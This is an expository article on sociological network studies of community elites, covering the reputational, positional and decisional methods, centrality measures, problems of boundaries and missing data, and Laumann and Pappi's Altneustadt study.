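# Network studies of community elites and organizations: inferring influence from position

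## Why researchers began to map ties among local leaders

In network studies of community elites, sociologists look for influence in the relations among a town's leaders. Researchers ask leading people, or the officers of leading organizations, whom they talk to about town affairs, whom they meet socially, and whom they exchange money, information and support with. They draw a network from the answers and infer who has influence from each person's or organization's place in it. The best-known studies, from the 1970s, concern two towns given the pseudonyms Altneustadt, in West Germany, and Towertown, in the American Midwest.

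By then American social scientists had been arguing for about twenty years about who runs a town. Sociologists tended to find a small group of businessmen in charge, while political scientists tended to find shifting sets of people, each active on an issue or two. The two camps also used different methods, so it was hard to tell whether they had studied different kinds of town or only asked different questions.

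### Reputations, posts and decisions

Floyd Hunter, a social worker who had turned to sociology, started the argument with a study of Atlanta, *Community Power Structure* (1953). It uses what critics later called the reputational method, which is to ask informants who is powerful. Domhoff describes the procedure in *Atlanta*, an article that openly takes Hunter's side. Hunter gathered 175 names from the Chamber of Commerce, the League of Women Voters, a council of civic bodies, newspaper reporters and others, and 14 well-informed professionals picked the top leaders from these lists. He kept the 40 people with the most votes and managed to interview 27 of them. He asked who the most important leaders were, how well the interviewee knew the others on the list, and which two issues mattered most to the city. Only five people from outside the list received four or more nominations, and Hunter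 added them. The method measures reputed influence, meaning how influential informants say somebody is.

Most of the people Hunter interviewed believed that power in Atlanta lay with a few men, chiefly owners, top executives and corporate lawyers of the biggest local businesses. These men lived in the same neighbourhood, belonged to the same clubs and sat on each other's boards. Hunter described them as overlapping cliques rather than a single pyramid, with the bankers leading on one matter and the utility men on another.

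Political scientists objected that the choice of the first informants and the wording of the questions could bias the results, and that a reputation might come from newspaper publicity or a single success. Hunter's own interviews give some support to the worry about wording. A majority named the chairman of Coca-Cola as the most important leader, yet 21 of the 27 thought the chairman of the power company was the best man to head a new policy committee. Domhoff's explanation, that the Coca-Cola chairman was absorbed in state and national politics, is plausible, but it means that "most important" and "best able to get something done here" are different reputations.

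Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, made the more basic complaint in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) that the claim of a ruling elite can take a form that no evidence could refute. If a town's visible leaders turn out not to rule it, a believer can say that hidden leaders stand behind them, and if those do not rule either, that others stand behind these. In a passage that Domhoff quotes, Dahl also complained that Hunter had not examined an array of specific cases to test his main hypothesis. He made the same charge against the sociologist C. Wright Mills.

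Mills had studied the whole United States, using a different method. *The Power Elite* (1956) starts with the people at the top of the corporations, the government and the military, and examines their social and economic connections. This is the positional method, which identifies elites by listing the holders of top posts. In the steps described in *Methods of Elite Identification* (Hoffmann-Lange 2018), the researcher decides roughly how many people to include, chooses the sectors of society that matter, picks the most important organizations in each, finds the top positions in those organizations, and looks up who holds them. The method works on a large scale. A 1995 German study listed 3,941 post-holders in 14 sectors and interviewed 2,341 of them.

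Listing people by the posts they hold does not show who uses those posts to exert influence. It also misses people who matter because they are well informed, well connected or good at bargaining, whatever their title. The method provides no rule for deciding how far down an organization to go, or how to weigh a bank director against a union secretary. If everyone counts equally, the sector with the most names on the list has the most effect on the overall picture of the elite.

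Dahl answered with a study of his own city, New Haven in Connecticut, published as *Who Governs?* in 1961. His decisional method traces who took part in actual decisions and whose proposals or vetoes succeeded. Hoffmann-Lange reports that he followed decisions in several policy domains during the 1950s through observation, documents, newspapers and interviews, and identified 50 top leaders and 1,063 lesser ones. Only 32 of the lesser leaders, about 3%, took part in more than one domain, and only three of the top 50 had successfully started or stopped policies in more than one. Of the other top leaders, 27 had prevailed in only one decision. Eleven of the 50 were among the city's social and economic notables.

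Tracing decisions misses the issues that never come up for one. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, among others, argued that powerful people can keep an issue off the agenda, which leaves the researcher no decision to trace. Officials may also guess what a powerful person would oppose and leave it out of their proposals, so that the person shapes the outcome without appearing in any record. Tracing decisions can also overstate a participant's influence, since someone active in a decision may only be acting for someone else. These gaps are hard to fill. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that Bachrach and Baratz's own approach does not help empirical analysis. The difficulty recalls Dahl's earlier worry about hidden rulers, because influence that leaves no trace is hard to tell from no influence.

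The methods largely agreed when both were applied to Atlanta. Kent Jennings, a political scientist from Dahl's side of the dispute, studied the city again and published the results in 1964. By Domhoff's count, his list of reputed leaders included 23 of Hunter's top 27, and Jennings found that most of the people on it had been influential in at least one of the issue areas he studied. Domhoff calls this a complete vindication, which seems too strong. The finding is good evidence that reputations in Atlanta reflected real influence, but influence over one or more issues is a much lower standard than control of the city, and Dahl's specialized leaders in New Haven would have met it too.

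### What a list of leaders leaves out

In *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, Domhoff writes that after the quarrels of the 1950s and 1960s, researchers came to see that each of their methods produces a list of people together with their connections to each other, to organizations and to issues. For most of the dispute, they had focused on the list of people. A reputation, a post or a record of participation is a fact about one person, and two towns could have identical lists even if the leaders met weekly in one and barely spoke in the other. Whether a town has "an elite" or merely several prominent people depends on these ties, so researchers could not use the lists alone to settle the question that had started the argument.

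Hunter's material already gave researchers reason to study relations among leaders. He had asked his interviewees how well they knew each other, and his account of policy in Atlanta largely describes conversations. An idea came up among friends at lunch or in a club. If it seemed sound, they tried it on members of other cliques, then brought it to one of two private discussion groups that drew on a cross-section of the city's leaders. A committee might follow, and perhaps a background story in the newspaper. The Chamber of Commerce or a civic organization would announce the proposal only when its backers were ready, and they often dropped it earlier if they expected resistance. If policy takes shape like this, researchers who study only public decisions miss the earlier stages, and they need to record who talks to whom.

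Mapping ties among leaders can also reveal continuity that a list of names would miss. In *Persistence and Change in Interorganizational Elite Networks*, Lewis returned to a small Midwestern community twelve years after a first study of its leaders. Other individuals now held the leading places, and the organizations behind them had changed somewhat, but the overall structure remained.

Sociologists who took up this idea kept the older methods because they still needed a way to choose whom to interview, and reputations, posts and past decisions were the obvious criteria. Knoke (1993), in *Networks of Elite Structure and Decision Making*, describes network research on local and national elites as a combination of all these measures. On Hoffmann-Lange's reading of Knoke, this research makes it possible to compare the influence of individual members of an elite, which a list of posts cannot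 do. The comparison is valid only if a person's position in the network is related to influence, and testing that requires an exact way to describe position.

### Nodes, ties and distances

A network consists of nodes and ties. Each node is an actor, here a person or an organization, and each tie is a recorded relation between two actors, such as discussion, friendship, payment or support. Some ties are mutual by their nature, such as two people sitting on the same board. A directed tie runs from one actor to another and may not be returned. For example, a bank that gives money to a hospital has a directed tie to it. Answers to the question "Whom do you consult?" also record directed ties, because the person named may name somebody else.

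A path is a chain of ties from one actor to another, possibly through others. The distance between two actors is the number of ties in the shortest path between them. If the ties are directed, the path has to follow the direction of each tie, so the distance from a bank to a hospital can differ from the distance back, and there may be no path back at all.

The example below uses five actors in a row, with ties that run both ways:

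F1 – E1 – D – E2 – F2

E1 and D have a tie, so their distance is 1. The distance from F1 to F2 is 4, because the only path between them runs through E1, D and E2.

### Three measures of centrality

Centrality is a score for how central an actor is in a network. The idea is older than the studies of Altneustadt and Towertown. Alex Bavelas introduced it in 1948 for communication in small groups, and he supposed that more central members would have more influence. Experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon seemed to support this, linking centrality to who was perceived as the leader. Two decades of further experiments gave confusing and often contradictory results, while researchers proposed more and more competing formulas for centrality. Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, sorted these formulas into three families, each based on a different idea of what is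 special about a central position.

Degree counts an actor's direct ties. Write $a_{ik} = 1$ if actors $i$ and $k$ have a tie, and $a_{ik} = 0$ if they do not. The degree of actor $k$ is then

$$C_D(k) = \sum_{i \neq k} a_{ik}$$

Freeman treats degree as an index of activity: someone with many contacts is in the thick of things, at least locally.

Closeness uses the distances from an actor to all the others. Let $d_{ik}$ be the distance between $i$ and $k$, and $n$ the number of actors. The simplest version just adds up the distances, so that a low sum means a central actor. To get a score that rises with centrality, one divides the smallest possible sum, $n-1$, by the actual one:

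$$C_C(k) = \frac{n-1}{\sum_{i \neq k} d_{ik}}$$

An actor with a tie to everybody scores 1. Freeman interprets closeness in two ways. An actor close to all others depends little on go-betweens, and a message from that actor reaches the whole network quickly. The measure does not work if some actors have no path to others, because the distance between them is infinite, so researchers must deal with any cut-off actors before using it.

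Betweenness counts the shortest paths between other actors that run through the actor in question. Let $g_{ij}$ be the number of shortest paths between $i$ and $j$, and $g_{ij}(k)$ the number of those that pass through $k$. Then

$$C_B(k) = \sum_{i<j} \frac{g_{ij}(k)}{g_{ij}} \qquad (i, j \neq k)$$

A pair of actors adds 1 to $k$'s score if the only shortest path between them runs through $k$, and one half if there are two shortest paths and $k$ lies on one of them. Freeman connects betweenness with a potential for control, because a go-between can hold back or distort a message. The formula assumes that messages take the shortest route and that all shortest routes are equally likely, which is reasonable for a rumour but less obviously so for a grant of money.

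In the chain of five, D and the two E actors have two ties each, and the F actors have one each. D is one step from each E and two from each F, so its distances add up to 6. E1's distances are 1, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 7, and F1's are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. Four pairs can reach each other only through D: F1 and E2, F1 and F2, E1 and E2, and E1 and F2. Three pairs can reach each other only through E1: F1 and D, F1 and E2, and F1 and F2. No pair depends on F1. E2 has the same values as E1, and F2 the same as F1.

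| Actor | Degree | Sum of distances | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 6 | 0.67 | 4 |
| E1, E2 | 2 | 7 | 0.57 | 3 |
| F1, F2 | 1 | 10 | 0.40 | 0 |

D and the E actors have the same degree. D scores slightly better on the other two measures, but a single unrecorded tie could account for that lead. Suppose F1 and F2 have lunch together every week and the interviewer didn't learn of it. Adding that tie closes the chain into a ring of five, in which every actor has a degree of 2, distances that add up to 6, and a betweenness of 1. Even when the ties are recorded correctly, the scores don't establish who has power. In a later bargaining experiment on the same chain, actors away from the centre had the advantage.

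Laumann and Pappi (1976), in *Networks of Collective Action*, applied this kind of graph theory to the elite of Altneustadt and inferred each member's influence from closeness to the centre of the network. Burt (1977), in *Positions in Multiple Network Systems, Part Two*, studied relations among the same town's decision-makers, and *Community-Elite Influence Structures* (1977) extended the network approach. Research on Towertown applied this approach to ties between organizations. Melbeck (1998), in *Comparing Local Policy Networks*, compared the networks through which information about local policy travels in both towns. The table compares the main town studies and includes New Haven for contrast.

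| Town | Year of main publication | Kind of actor | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1953 | Persons | Acquaintance, shared clubs and boards |
| New Haven | 1961 | Persons | None as such; participation in decisions |
| Altneustadt | 1976 | Persons | Discussion of town affairs, social and business relations |
| Towertown | 1970s | Organizations | Shared leaders, money, information, support |

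## Deciding who is in the network and recording their ties

The scores for the chain of five assume that the researcher knows every actor and every tie. In a real town, the researcher has to decide who belongs to the network, which relations to ask about, how to word the questions, and how to handle answers that disagree and people who refuse to answer. Any of these choices can change which actor ranks as most central.

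### Drawing the boundary

The boundary of a network study is the rule for which actors to include. Edward Laumann, Peter Marsden and David Prensky wrote an influential chapter about it in 1983. Small, Perry and colleagues (2021), in *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis*, take the chapter's main point to be that network data are valid only if the boundary fits the social system or process the researcher wants to study. A study of who makes decisions about a town's hospital needs to include different people from a study of how rumours spread.

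Rawlings, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *How Are Social Network Data Collected?*, focus on the difference between realist and nominalist approaches. A realist uses a boundary that the actors themselves recognize, such as membership of the town council. A nominalist sets a boundary to suit the research question, such as the heads of the fifty largest organizations in town, whether or not they see themselves as a group. *On Network Theory* traces some of the confusion about what a network is to these two perspectives. The difference matters a lot in studying elites because a list of fifty people always yields some network, and somebody in it will have the highest score, even if the fifty have almost nothing to do with each other. A nominalist boundary therefore can't show by itself that the town has an elite.

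Few groups are isolated enough to have an obvious boundary. Kossinets (2006), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, mentions a monastery as a near exception and contrasts it with a famous study of 14 men in one room of an electrical plant. Researchers have analysed the ties among those men many times, but nobody knows how the men's contacts outside the room affected their work. A town is much more like that room than like a monastery.

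Researchers often select people by the positions they hold, the first of three approaches that Marin and Wellman (2011) take from the 1983 chapter. The other two are to include everyone who took part in certain events, and to begin with a few known leaders and follow their ties outward. The political scientist Franz Urban Pappi, Laumann's co-author on Altneustadt, later worked out a positional rule for towns in *Die Netzwerkanalyse als Methode zur Untersuchung der Struktur kommunaler Eliten* (1981), a German paper on network analysis and local elites. He notes that listing post-holders usually requires no interviews, and concentrates on how to decide which organizations are local. An organization with its seat in the town counts as local, because its location alone makes it depend on the town to some extent.

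The hard case is an organization based elsewhere that can steer a local decision, such as a higher authority entitled to give orders to a local office. Pappi asks whether the outside body decides for all towns of a certain kind or for this town alone. If a ministry sets staffing rules for every hospital in the state, it is part of the town's environment. If it decides whether this town's hospital closes, he says, the researcher cannot rule out in advance that the official in charge belongs to the local system. The test is sensible but leaves much to judgement, since a rule for "all towns with a naval base" may in practice apply to only one.

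Pappi also doubts that a list of post-holders is automatically a social system, and he suggests asking the people on it which of them are generally influential. Anyone they name is someone they have to take into account, and so belongs to the elite in a realist sense too. He avoids asking about influence on particular decisions at this stage because he wants to measure the lasting structure separately from the decisions it should explain. But reputed influence then helps decide who is in the network, so the study will miss anyone whose influence the others don't notice. The boundary question also comes up again for each decision, since people outside the elite may take an interest in it. Pappi expects the existing power structure to absorb these newcomers, but offers this as a conjecture.

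### What one missing actor can do

The chain of five shows what is at stake in the case of the outside body. Suppose that the five actors are the town's leaders, and that R is a regional authority in another city. R has ties to E1 and F2. A researcher who includes only actors with a seat in the town records the chain as before:

F1 – E1 – D – E2 – F2

With R in the network, E1 and F2 have a second route to each other. The distance between them falls from 3 to 2, and paths that used to run through D now run through R.

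| Actor | Closeness without R | Closeness with R | Betweenness without R | Betweenness with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4 | 2 |
| E1 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 3 | 5 |
| E2 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 3 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| F2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0 | 1 |
| R | – | 0.63 | – | 2 |

Without R, D is the most central actor on both measures. With R included, E1 is the most central on both and also has the highest degree, with three ties. Omitting R therefore changes the ranking of the remaining actors, even though R is not the most central actor itself. Nowell, Velez and colleagues (2018) write in *Studying Networks in Complex Problem Domains* that network measures are highly sensitive to boundary decisions, and that boundaries are harder to draw when the problem under study is more complex.

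### Choosing relations and asking about them

Leaving out a kind of relation can distort a network as much as leaving out an actor. Kossinets gives an example with seven actors, A to G, who are tied if they belong to the same group. The groups are ABC, CDE and DEFG. If the researcher does not know about CDE, the network splits into two unconnected pieces. In a town, CDE might be a hospital committee where members of two otherwise separate social circles meet. Kossinets argues for combining all the relevant contexts, because influence can travel along any of them. Researchers have usually analyzed each kind of relation separately, which is easier and lets them ask whether business ties and friendships connect the same people.

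Ties from shared membership are easy to collect from public records, but every pair of members counts the same. A board of 20 people produces 190 ties, including ties between members who have barely spoken. To find out who talks to whom, researchers usually have to ask the leaders, either by going through a list of names with each one or by asking for names from memory. Brewer (2000) found that people asked from memory forget a significant proportion even of their close contacts, and that prompting for more names, asking several questions and interviewing people again help only slightly to moderately.

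Many surveys limit how many names a respondent may give, which keeps the interview short. The limit caps out-degree, the number of ties that an actor sends by naming others. It does not cap in-degree, the number of times that others name the actor. It also lengthens distances. Suppose a study covers 50 leaders and allows three names each. Following the direction of the answers, a leader can reach at most 3 people in one step, another 9 in two steps and another 27 in three. That makes 39 people, so at least 10 of the other 49 are four or more steps away. The distances add up to at least

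$$3 \cdot 1 + 9 \cdot 2 + 27 \cdot 3 + 10 \cdot 4 = 142$$

and the leader's closeness cannot exceed 49/142, or about 0.35. A leader who talks to all 49 others every week has a true closeness of 1, and the survey cannot show it.

Researchers can recover some of the lost ties by counting a tie even if only one of the two people reports it. As Kossinets points out, this works best where people with many contacts are mostly in touch with people who have few. A shopkeeper with two contacts in the elite will name the mayor even if the mayor has no room on the list for the shopkeeper. Two leaders with 20 contacts each may well leave each other out, and their tie is then missing from the data. A limit on names is therefore especially likely to miss ties among the most active leaders, which are often the ties that researchers studying elites most want to find.

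Without a limit, people differ in how freely they name others. Pappi proposes a model that separates this from how often others name them. It applies to the question about reputed influence and works with sectors, such as business or the churches. Let $m_{ij}$ be how often members of sector $i$ name members of sector $j$, and $\bar m_{ij}$ how often they could have named one but did not. Then

$$\log \frac{m_{ij}}{\bar m_{ij}} = \theta + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}$$

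$\theta$ reflects the overall density of the network, $\alpha_i$ how freely sector $i$ names others, and $\beta_j$ how often sector $j$ is named. $\gamma_{ij}$ captures any effect specific to the pair of sectors, such as business leaders naming politicians unusually often. In the simplest case, $\gamma_{ij}$ is zero and $\alpha_i = \beta_i$ for every sector, so naming is mutual and a sector's power depends only on how much it takes part.

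### One-sided answers and refusals

If a banker says that she discusses town affairs with the mayor, and the mayor does not name her, the researcher has three options. One is to keep the direction of the answer, which makes sense for questions about advice or money. For discussion, which by its nature involves both people, the researcher will usually want a tie without direction, and has to choose a rule for symmetrizing the answers. Write $x_{ij} = 1$ if $i$ names $j$, and $x_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. A lenient rule records a tie if either person reports it, and a strict rule only if both do:

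$$a_{ij} = \max(x_{ij}, x_{ji}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_{ij} = \min(x_{ij}, x_{ji})$$

The lenient rule lets people gain ties by claiming important friends. The strict rule protects against this, but it treats every forgotten name as proof that there is no tie. Limiting how many names people can give makes the strict rule miss even more ties, because anyone with more contacts than the limit has to leave some out.

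The choice of rule matters even more when people refuse to take part. Suppose that E1, the most central actor once R is in the network, declines the interview and everybody else answers correctly. The lenient rule keeps every tie, because F1, D and R report theirs to E1. Under the strict rule, E1 has no ties and F1 is also isolated. The other four actors form a chain from D through E2 and F2 to R, in which E2 and F2 are jointly the most central.

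Refusals can affect a large part of the record. If Hunter had asked the 27 leaders he interviewed in Atlanta to report all their ties within his list of 40, he would have had two answers for 351 of the 780 possible pairs, one answer for another 351, and none for 78. Under the lenient rule, which accepts one person's report, a tenth of the pairs would be blank. Under the strict rule, which requires both, the 13 people without an interview could have no ties, which affects 429 pairs, or 55% of the total.

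Kossinets uses a network of seven actors to compare leaving people out of a survey with their refusing to answer it. Leaving out one actor lowers the average degree by about a quarter, from 3.1 to 2.3. If three actors are listed but do not answer, the others' reports restore enough ties to keep the loss under 15%. Those reports can restore ties only if the survey asks people to name each other. If it asks which groups they belong to and the researcher has no other source, a refusal removes all of that person's memberships, which has the same effect as leaving the person out.

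He also simulated these errors on a real network of 16,726 physicists who had written papers together. Boundary errors and limits on answers could dramatically change measures of the whole network. One such measure is clustering, roughly the chance that two people with a common contact are also in contact with each other. Missing groups, or a limit on how many groups each person reports, raised clustering, while refusals lowered it, so the same elite could look more or less cliquish depending on how the data went missing.

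### How well people remember their ties

This section has so far treated people's answers as correct. Between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, the anthropologist H. Russell Bernard, the mathematician Peter Killworth and their colleague Lee Sailer tested that assumption in seven experiments. *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (Bernard, Killworth and colleagues, 1984) reviews the results. In the first experiment, deaf people in Washington who typed to each other over the telephone ranked the members of their group by how much they communicated with them. Twenty-five of them then kept logs for three weeks. The person they had communicated with most, according to the logs, was among the four they had ranked highest only 52% of the time. Later experiments covered amateur radio operators, an office, a university department, a fraternity and users of an early electronic mail system. Across all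 the data, people could recall or predict less than half of their communication.

Asking about a more recent period improved accuracy a little. People who habitually kept records, such as the radio operators, were no more accurate than others, and age, sex and centrality in the group did not explain who was accurate. People gave about the same answers to "who do you like?" as to "who do you talk to?" This complicates town studies that ask about discussion and friendship separately and then compare the two networks. If the networks look alike, the leaders may really talk to their friends, or they may have answered both questions from the same general sense of whom they feel close to.

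Other studies in the review are less discouraging. At a doughnut shop in Manhattan, observed and reported interactions among 20 regular customers correlated at 0.69. Community leaders in rural Mexico gave accurate answers about public facts, such as when their village got electricity, but disagreed about private habits. Interviews may likewise be more reliable on who sits on which board than on who confides in whom. When the British Post Office checked telephone diaries against monitored calls, it found that people who made few calls tended to report too many, and people who made very many reported too few. If leaders err in the same way, a survey will understate how much more active the busiest of them are.

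It is unclear how far these findings apply to elites. Bernard and his colleagues compared answers with behaviour over days or weeks, whereas a town study usually wants to know about lasting relations. A leader who names the mayor as a regular discussion partner can be right even if they did not meet last week. But a study that infers influence from the flow of information does need to know who actually talks to whom. Bernard, Killworth and Sailer thought the errors too large for any statistical repair, but the anthropologist A. Kimball Romney and his associates soon reported progress in recovering accurate information from the same data. *On the Validity of Perceived Social Structure* (Lee and Butts 2020) describes models, developed from this line of work, that infer the network from people's reports while allowing for errors in them.

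### Centrality scores from incomplete records

Errors in the record affect conclusions about influence only if they change the centrality scores. *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (2006) reports tests on random networks with ties or actors added or removed at random. Accuracy declined smoothly and predictably as errors increased, and the different centrality measures responded similarly. Dense networks generally gave the most accurate scores, but sparse networks did better when ties were missing. The results suggest that researchers could put a margin of error around each score, at least for random networks with random errors.

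Real networks seem to be less uniform. In *Structural Effects of Network Sampling Coverage I*, Smith and Moody removed actors at random from 12 real networks, and bias again generally grew with the share of missing actors. Lucchese introduced 15 kinds of flaw, such as misspelled names and spurious companies, into six networks of companies that share board members. Degree was far more resistant to these flaws than betweenness or harmonic centrality, a variant of closeness that also works when some actors are disconnected from the others.

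The network with R shows why. If a researcher misses any one of its six ties, E1 still has the highest degree, although it shares first place in three of the six cases. E1 ranks first alone on closeness in only one case. It shares first place in two and falls behind other actors in two. In the last case, F1 is cut off and the other five actors have equal closeness. A missing tie changes the degree of only two actors, but it can change distances throughout the network. One tie matters much less in a larger and denser network.

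*Estimating point centrality using different network sampling techniques* (1991) comes closest to the town studies. It uses data on organizations in Towertown and a town called River City to examine how accurately a researcher could estimate an organization's centrality in the information and money networks from a sample. Accuracy depends on the share of the network sampled, the sampling procedure, and the network's size and density. More recently, *Assessing the impact of sampling bias on node centralities* examined the same problem in synthetic and biological networks. It reports that more than 100 centrality indices are now available, so researchers also have to check whether a result holds under a different index.

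Most of these tests remove actors or ties at random, but refusals in a town are unlikely to be random. The busiest leaders may have the least time for an interview, and people who prefer to work unseen have a reason to decline. In *Network sampling coverage II*, Smith, Moody and Morgan (2017) instead examined what happens when central actors are more or less likely than others to be missing. To guard against this problem, researchers studying a town can keep refusers on the list, collect what the others say about them, and calculate the scores under both the lenient and the strict rule.

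## How closeness to the centre was read as influence in Altneustadt

The survey of Altneustadt's leaders began as an addition to a community study. In *Themenschwerpunkte einer Wissenschaftlerlaufbahn*, an account of his career, Pappi (2015) recalls that he won his first research grant, for the community study, in the spring of 1970 while working at a social science data archive in Cologne. He had earlier taught a seminar in Munich that required Hunter's book on Atlanta and Dahl's on New Haven. In the summer of 1970 he attended a course in Ann Arbor, Michigan, hoping to meet Laumann, but learned that Laumann had already left to spend a sabbatical at Pappi's own archive. They started working together when Pappi got home. They added the elite survey, which his grant proposal had not mentioned, to test whether network analysis could describe a town's power structure and explain how its collective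 decisions turned out.

### The town and its 46 leaders

Altneustadt is Jülich, a small town in North Rhine-Westphalia. Pappi (1971) uses the name Jülich in the archived data, *Gemeindestudie Jülich (Elite)*. The project included three surveys besides the one of the elite. A companion survey of scientists, *Gemeindestudie Jülich (Wissenschaftler)*, covers their moves between organizations, their working conditions and how well they had settled into a small town with a very mixed population.

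In the introduction to *Networks of Collective Action*, Laumann and Pappi ask whether Altneustadt is like Drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is convenient to study. The comparison suits a trial of a new method, but findings from one town cannot show how German towns in general are run. The book also includes a systematic comparison of Altneustadt with other German cities.

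Laumann and Pappi chose the elite by two older methods, position and reputation. Interviewers questioned 46 people in March and April 1971 with a standardized questionnaire. The leaders described the coalitions in the town's political leadership, their contacts with influential people and groups, their own influence, and the time they spent on town affairs. They listed their offices, clubs and committees. They also gave their views on four local disputes, which concerned municipal reorganization, a school for children of all denominations, new industry and municipal investment. For each dispute, they said what they thought other people and groups wanted.

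Laumann and Pappi also assigned each influential to an institutional sector of the town and ranked the influentials by influence. The ranking gave them something to compare the network with. The network alone would show who was near the centre, but it would give them no separate reason to call that person influential.

### From answers to distances

The study distinguishes three relations: business or professional dealings, informal social contact, and discussion of community affairs. Laumann and Pappi treated each relation as a separate network and calculated the distances between leaders within it. Two leaders can be close in one network and far apart in another. For example, a banker and a union secretary might sit on the same committee but never have dinner together.

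The mathematics came from Ann Arbor, where the mathematician Frank Harary and Dorwin Cartwright, who headed the Center for Group Dynamics, had shown how to use graph theory to analyse social networks. Laumann had attended their seminar and recommended their 1965 book to Pappi as preparation for the elite survey.

Unlike a count of direct ties, path distances take indirect contact into account. They make sense only if the list includes the people who connect the leaders. Pappi writes that he and Laumann wanted networks with the clearest possible boundaries for this reason.

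An invented example with nine leaders shows the procedure. Five, C1 to C5, belong to one party and all discuss town affairs with each other. Three, S1 to S3, belong to a rival party and do the same. G belongs to neither party and talks only to C1 and S1. The table gives the path distances. C2 to C5 share one row, and S2 and S3 share another, because the leaders within each row have identical positions.

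| | C1 | C2–C5 | G | S1 | S2, S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C2–C5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| G | 1 | 2 | – | 1 | 2 |
| S1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | – | 1 |
| S2, S3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The sum of each leader's distances to the other eight is 13 for C1, 14 for G, 17 for S1 and C2 through C5, and 23 for S2 and S3. C1 is the most central by closeness, narrowly ahead of G.

The full table for 46 leaders has 1,035 distances for each relation, or 2,070 if the direction of the answers counts. It is hard to see a structure in that many numbers, so Laumann and Pappi turned the distances into maps.

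### From distances to a map

Smallest space analysis, which Louis Guttman developed, draws each actor as a point. The points have to lie so that the order of the distances on the map matches the order of the distances in the network. Let $d_{ij}$ be the path distance between actors $i$ and $j$, and $\delta_{ij}$ the straight-line distance between their points. A perfect map meets this condition for every two pairs of actors:

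$$d_{ij} < d_{kl} \;\Rightarrow\; \delta_{ij} < \delta_{kl}$$

If two leaders are 1 step apart and two others are 3 steps apart, the first two must be closer together on the map, though not necessarily three times closer. "Smallest space" refers to the aim of using as few dimensions as possible, often two in practice, so that the result fits on a page.

Usually no perfect map exists, and a computer program moves the points around until the order is as nearly right as it can make it. Guttman's coefficient of alienation measures what is still wrong:

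$$K = \sqrt{1-\mu^2}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum \delta_{ij}\,\delta^{*}_{ij}}{\sum \delta_{ij}^2}$$

The $\delta^{*}_{ij}$ are the same map distances, reassigned among the pairs so that their order fits the network. If the order already fits, $\delta^{*}_{ij}$ equals $\delta_{ij}$ for every pair, and $K$ is 0.

The nine leaders fit perfectly on a line. In fact they fit in many ways, and here are two of them:

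| | C2–C5 | C1 | G | S1 | S2, S3 | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.56 |
| Map B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.47 |

Both maps have a $K$ of 0. If the centre of the map is the average position of the nine points, G is closest to it on map A and C1 is closest on map B. The network data can't show which map is right, because they fix only the order of the distances. The problem is smaller with 46 leaders, because many more pairs have to be in order and the points have less room to move. Even so, small differences in distance from the centre don't mean much. Path distances are a better basis for ranking individuals.

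Two dimensions can also be too few. Suppose a leader has seven contacts who have no ties to each other. Each contact is 1 step from the leader and 2 steps from the other contacts, so a correct map would put the contacts farther from each other than from the leader. This is impossible on a flat page. When seven points surround a centre, at least two of them are less than 60 degrees apart, and those two are closer to each other than the farther of them is to the centre. Placing the seven at equal angles on a circle gives a $K$ of only about 0.07, which looks like an excellent fit, yet every contact is nearer to the two contacts beside it than to the leader. This makes it especially hard to correctly draw someone who connects people with no other ties to each other, which is the kind of person the study is most meant to find.

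The map also doesn't show which ties exist or which way they run. Left, right, up and down have no meaning unless the researcher finds one, for example by noticing that the business leaders are all on one side. This kind of grouping is easier to see on a map than in a table of distances.

### Why the centre should mean influence

Laumann and Pappi read closeness to the centre as influence by relying on the principle of integrative centrality, that the actors who coordinate a system stand at the centre of its network. They needed this principle because neither graph theory nor smallest space analysis implies that central people are powerful. Somebody who brings business, the churches, the schools and the parties to an agreement has to reach all of them, directly or through very few go-betweens, while somebody who speaks for the shopkeepers mostly needs to know shopkeepers. Coordinators should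 therefore be in the middle of the map, and people with one special interest towards the edge, near others who share it.

Pappi later specified that he expected to find the town council and administration at the centre. He counts them as the integrative core of a local elite because they carry out tasks of the town as a whole and not just tasks within it. Business leaders are much less oriented to the town, and when they do deal with it, they mostly care about the local economy. He thinks roughly the same is true of schools and churches. He puts clubs and associations on the periphery too, although they may voice more local interests.

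A survey could contradict this principle. If factory owners filled the centre of the discussion network and the mayor was at its edge, either the town's real coordinators would be in business or the principle would be wrong. A survey could also check whether reputed influence falls with distance from the centre, as the principle predicts. The discussion network is the fairest test because it records the activity that the principle is about. A lawyer may be at the centre of the business network because everyone needs contracts, which is little evidence of who coordinates the town.

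Inferring influence from coordination is weaker than inferring coordination from centrality. A town clerk who arranges every meeting and passes on every message coordinates a great deal but may decide nothing. Laumann and Pappi must also assume that coordinators shape the agreements they help to bring about. This is plausible for a mayor, but whether it is true of people in general is an empirical question that the outcomes of the town's controversies can help to answer.

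### The CDU clique and its SPD rival

In the network of informal relations among Altneustadt's leaders, Laumann and Pappi found a dominant clique associated with the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), the main centre-right party, and a rival clique associated with the Social Democratic Party (SPD). They examined how each clique was divided internally and compared values and political strategies within and between the two.

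To simplify this network they used condensation, which works on directed ties. It first groups people into sets whose members can all reach each other by following the direction of the answers. Suppose the mayor names a bank director as a social contact, the bank director names the head of the hospital, and the head of the hospital names the mayor. Each can reach the other two, so the three form one set. Two trade unionists who name each other form another. A teacher who names the mayor and one of the unionists, but whom nobody names, is a set of one. Condensation then shrinks each set to one point and keeps only the ties between sets. The six people become three points, with one arrow from the teacher to the mayor's set and one to the unionists' set.

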